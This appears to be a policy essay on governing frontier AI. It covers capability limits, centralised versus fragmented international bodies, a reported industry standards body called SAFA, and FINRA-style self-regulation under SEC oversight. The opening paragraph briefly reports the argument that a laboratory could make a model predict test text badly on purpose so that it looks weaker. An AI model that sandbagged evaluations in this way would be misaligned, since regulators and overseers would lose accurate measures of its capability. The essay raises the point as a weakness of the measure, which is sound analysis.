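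Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory at its perplexity limit could keep making its model more capable. It could also make a model look weaker by having it predict the test text badly on purpose.

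Other tests could supplement perplexity, but each would have the same problems of secrecy and short useful life as other evaluations. The 32 governments that want an institution to convene when models cross thresholds face the same difficulty, because they would first have to agree on who measures the thresholds and how.

Capability limits also depend on every other task. Officials need compute tracking to find laboratories that have not joined, weight security to stop thieves from obtaining a model above the limit, and incident reports to judge whether the safeguards work. A body with only one task could not run this system. Companies could not easily run it themselves either, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, and a laboratory that stayed out would take customers from those that joined. Governments, at least in the United States and China,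 would have to authorise the agreement and apply it to laboratories that had not joined.

### One broad body or several narrow ones?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international regimes to compare centralised and fragmented governance. They found that a central institution would have more political power and avoid duplicated effort, but could be slow and brittle, and would struggle to combine strict rules with wide participation. They also warned that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than fragmentation.

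**Forum shopping** means taking a question to the organisation most likely to give the answer one wants. With several AI bodies, a state that disliked one body's safety standard could ask a trade or telecoms organisation for a looser one. Defenders of a broad body think it would prevent this, but a powerful state can still create a rival forum, as China did on the Mekong. Forum shopping can also help when states fail to agree in one forum. Britain, France and Japan stayed out of the September call but accepted common evaluation methods in Paris.

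Small states benefit least from having several organisations to choose from. allAfrica reports that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. A government with two officials working on AI can follow one organisation but would struggle to follow five, while a large company can send staff to all of them. This is probably the best argument for holding the meetings in one place, even if different groups of states take the decisions.

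The usual objection to a broad body is that it would be slow. A dispute over chips could hold up an urgent rule on incident reports, because states would trade one against the other. But organisations with narrower subjects than a general AI body can be slow too. The ITU revises its treaty every three or four years, and the Wassenaar members took four years to repair a rule that hampered security researchers. The decision rule affects speed more than breadth does, and a broad body could let technical committees adopt test methods by majority vote while governments argued about chips. States might still block the committees' budget to get their way on chips, a risk that a separate organisation with its own funds would avoid.

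**A single point of failure** is a part whose breakdown stops the whole system. A single AI organisation could make a mistake that every member copied, fall under the influence of a few companies, or lose its largest contributor. Separate bodies would contain such damage only if the others could carry on without the one that failed. If each body had its own task, no other body would be able to take over that task, so a system of four bodies could have four single points of failure. Having several organisations test the same models gives better protection, and national institutes already do this.

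Cihon, Maas and Kemp recommended watching whether the fragmented system organises itself. There are some signs that it is doing so. The Paris signatories named the existing network of testing institutes as a place to make evaluation methods and results comparable, instead of founding another. Britain and Norway, which took different sides on the September call, agreed in November to share testing practice between AISI and its Norwegian counterpart. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers computing infrastructure and defence, and creates no legal obligations.

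Agreement on methods can make national decisions more compatible without a central authority. In July, Guterres argued that "safety travels with the technology" once countries share an approach to testing, risk and liability, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’* by UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre. The difficulty is that someone has to decide to hold back a dangerous model before its developer releases it, and none of the texts that governments signed in autumn 2026 gives an international body that power.

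## Who would hold a specialised AI body to account?

A body that could hold back a dangerous model would affect people all over the world, most of whom would never learn who sat on its board. Voters can remove a territorial government, although they judge it on taxes and schools as well as on AI. Single-purpose boards get little attention even locally, as the low turnout in special-district elections suggests. Moving away frees a resident from a library district but would not protect anyone from a cyber attack that uses a foreign company's model. Accountability therefore depends mostly on who appoints the body's leaders, who funds it, who can overrule it and who can close it.

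### A standards body without a supervisor

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body on their own, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They hope to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists its planned tasks:

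- Supporting tests by outsiders before a developer releases a model.
- Writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Working out what the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises require in practice.
- Setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The companies first wanted federal oversight. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that industry would fund and the government would supervise, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), and the treasury secretary helped to develop a government version. But *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that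 a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to 李, the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new rules, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

Reports of the plan do not explain how SAFA would enforce anything. It could criticise or expel a member, but an expelled company could keep selling its models.

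李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, but that SAFA's standards could cover them once their models became capable enough. SAFA would define "capable enough", so three companies would have a large say in when their competitors came under the rules.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The federal testing centre, CAISI, already does some of this work. Some members doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add their own.

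The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). As scientific advisers, they were considering Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the field well, but METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports and Christiano has a duty to one of the new body's founders.

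By early December 2026 the companies had not announced a launch. Stan reported that the six signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Those auditors could start work before SAFA has decided who qualifies as an auditor or what standard a laboratory has to meet.

### How the SEC supervises FINRA

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation with public powers. Brokers that deal with the public must belong to it by law, so a firm can escape its rules only by leaving the business. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. It also judges contested cases, through what the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, calls the functional equivalent of administrative law judges.

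The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, publishes most of FINRA's proposed rules for comment and must approve them before they take effect. It can also rewrite existing rules, hear appeals from firms that FINRA has punished, and revoke FINRA's registration. A firm that loses at the SEC can go to a federal appeals court. The Cato Institute (2026) suggests that under a similar arrangement for AI, accredited evaluators could test models for specific dangers such as cyber attacks, without covering every model.

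FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). The board itself appoints the public governors, who have no material business relationship with a member firm. If the industry's governors vote together and all 22 governors vote, they need one public governor to block a proposal, because an 11 to 11 tie is not a majority, and two to pass one. Small changes in the public governors' loyalties can therefore decide a vote. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports a concern about such "composition drift" at FINRA.

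The planned SAFA would follow FINRA in having companies write and fund their own rules, but it would not have compulsory membership, SEC oversight or a right of appeal.

### Private bodies, the courts and the president

If Congress gave SAFA powers like FINRA's, opponents could invoke the private nondelegation doctrine, which lets a private body help to govern only if a public agency supervises it and has the final word. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion could put the firm out of business before any public official had looked at the case.

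US horse racing regulation shows how much government supervision of a private regulator courts may require. In 2020 Congress put a private authority in charge of doping and safety rules. An appeals court struck the law down in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules, and Congress added that power within weeks. Appeals courts then disagreed about whether the authority could enforce the rules, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to them. The Court had just upheld a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions.

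In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Courts require a self-regulator to answer to an agency, which now answers to the president. Thomas thinks the self-regulator's own board would still provide some independence, because the president could not remove its members. Thomas would also limit the agency's edits to listed subjects and allow courts to review them. But an agency that must approve every rule could still block the board's rules by approving none. SAFA would avoid this problem because it would have no legal powers, but for the same reason it could not make anyone obey.

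### FINRA's record

Bernard Madoff ran his fraud through a brokerage that FINRA and its predecessor supervised. The SEC, a public regulator, also missed it, despite several detailed complaints.

The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 using disciplinary records that FINRA publishes. Seven per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but other firms hired many of them. FINRA's records showed this problem, but its discipline did not keep repeat offenders out of the industry.

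Industry funding does seem to lead to more inspections. When Congress considered a similar body for investment advisers, whom the SEC oversees directly, supporters pointed out that the SEC had examined about 8 per cent of them in 2011. More than half of brokers were examined that year. These figures don't measure how good the inspectors were.

In 2025 the *Washington Examiner* published a case for abolishing organisations such as FINRA, describing them as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". FINRA is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets citizens request federal agencies' records. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), also in the *Examiner*, argued that AI might still need such an organisation, because frontier models develop faster than federal agencies usually write rules.

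### Expertise and capture

Testing frontier models requires people who are scarce and expensive. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and argues that Congress will not pay civil servants that much, but a private body could. Governments can recruit strong testers with public money, as Britain's AISI has done, but AISI competes for them with the companies it tests.

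The main risk is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Thomas replies that rivals want each other scrutinised, because each rule burdens some developers more than others. That rivalry should help with rules that affect companies unequally, but it would do little about rules that all of them find inconvenient, such as a short deadline for reporting incidents. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's own staff also shows that a supervisor who depends on the industry's expertise may not notice what the industry has missed.

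Rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company earning $10 billion and 20 per cent from one earning $50 million. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them.

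Thomas thinks such costs are small compared with the cost of frontier computing power. That is true for a company training with more than 10²⁶ operations, the initial threshold Thomas proposes for membership. It is less true for small developers that adapt open models, and a later capability test could bring those developers under the rules.

A government can also exclude small companies. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reported complaints about secrecy after the White House met the largest developers in August.

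*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, rejects self-policing altogether. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI within six months, much as the government does for dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. Elected officials would be clearly responsible for the rules, but a president who dismisses the risks could tell the agencies to relax the hazard levels.

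### Taking the rules away from the companies

Nguyen and colleagues would divide a frontier AI body into three parts, each with its own structure and budget. One would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, one would build shared testing tools, and one would evaluate models. AI companies would not fund the first part, but they could pay for the tools, perhaps through an existing engineering organisation such as MLCommons. Nguyen and colleagues compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and whose ratings damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

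They also want answers on several other points:

- **National security.** A body with early access to every laboratory's models would be a major target for spies, and some of its findings would be military secrets.
- **Legitimacy.** Allies may not accept an American body that industry pays for as the judge of international standards. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
- **Access.** Evaluators now often see a model only on the developer's terms, one release at a time. A body needs guaranteed access.
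- **Measurement.** A certificate from one moment is a poor guide to a system that changes afterwards.

Standards and evaluations are hard to separate completely, because testers often discover that a standard is out of date. But the people who write standards can learn from testers without taking money from the companies.

The law professor Stavros Gadinis goes further in keeping rule-making away from both companies and the White House. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that laboratories already have safety frameworks and internal reviews but lack a written standard and outside auditors to check that they follow it.

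Gadinis uses international accounting as a model. Accountants' professional bodies set up a standards committee in 1973. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed, and in 2001 a board independent of the industry replaced it. Board members work full-time, give up their ties to firms and draw salaries from a foundation they do not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not change its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

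The comparison supports Gadinis's claim that private standards can spread across borders, but it also shows that a government's refusal to recognise them forced the reform. A standard does not guarantee a good audit. The United States had independent accounting standards when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, yet Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. The next year Congress created a public board to inspect auditors. AI auditors will have the same difficulty if the laboratories choose and pay them, as they will under the White House accord.

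| Question | SAFA, as reported | FINRA | Thomas's AI body | International accounting board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the leaders? | The founding companies | Firms elect most industry governors, and the board appoints public ones | Industry and independent governors must both approve independent ones, and an agency can veto them | A foundation, with a veto for regulators |
| Who pays? | Probably the companies | Mostly member firms | A levy on sellers of computing power | The foundation |
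| Who can overrule it? | Nobody outside | The SEC, then the courts | An agency, then the courts | Each government can decline a standard |
| Who can end its role? | The founding companies | Congress or the SEC | Congress | Governments that stop requiring its standards |

### Remedies

If public officials appointed the board, it would be clear whom to blame for a bad one. For example, the SEC appoints the members of the American board that oversees auditors. In 2025, after a change of president, that board's chair left at the request of the SEC's new chairman. Requiring approval from both industry and independent governors, as Thomas proposes, guards against such political pressure, but it could also favour uncontroversial candidates.

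A levy would reduce the founders' influence over the budget. At $1 million each, 150 engineers would cost $150 million a year. If three companies split that equally and one withdrew, the body would lose the money to pay 50 of them. Thomas's levy would fall on everyone who buys computing power from American providers, which would spread the cost widely but make foreign customers pay for a body in which they have no vote.

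A regulator has most influence over a specialised body when it can act if the body does not. Thomas would let an agency ask the body for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. The agency would also decide which developers must belong, since existing members could otherwise set the membership criteria to suit themselves. Thomas suggests that, until Congress passes such a law, the government could buy AI only from companies that meet standards CAISI has approved.

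The body could publish its votes, reasons and test results, and give secret findings to cleared officials and a congressional committee. It should also publish how much it has withheld and at whose request, because a developer's claim of commercial secrecy deserves more doubt than a warning that publication could help someone build weapons.

Appeals need to be much faster than they are in finance, because a model may be obsolete before a case has passed through a board, an agency and a court. If a ban stays in force during the appeal, a developer with one product might fail before winning, much as Alpine feared. If the appeal suspends the ban, people may have the dangerous model before the case is decided. A supervisor could limit both risks by ruling within days. Usually only the developer can appeal, so nobody can contest an approval. The Delaware commission's compact offers a better precedent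 because it lets any objector challenge a decision on a project.

An expiry date would force Congress to decide whether the body should keep its powers, but only if they would lapse without a vote to renew them. Congress's authorisation of the federal futures regulator lapsed in 2013, and the agency carried on for years because Congress kept funding it. With a binding expiry date, however, companies that disliked the body could end its powers by delaying the vote. They would gain less from delay if a separate, permanent law required them to report incidents.

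People in countries without frontier developers would still have no say. Thomas would give foreign companies neither votes nor board seats, partly because their staff could not get clearance for tests on weapons. That reason does not apply to rules on incident reports, auditors' qualifications or notice before a company cuts off foreign users, and foreign governments could vote on those without seeing secret tests. Britain already has a way to influence standards, since the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help developers write them without seeking to impose any, but Barbados has no testers who could make such an offer.

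The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a partial answer, because it must include the leading states in air transport and also represent every major region. An AI body could reserve seats in the same way and pay for the staff of members that cannot afford their own. Its founders would have to accept that countries that build no models could outvote them, so they are unlikely to offer these seats unless governments require it as a condition of selling in their markets.
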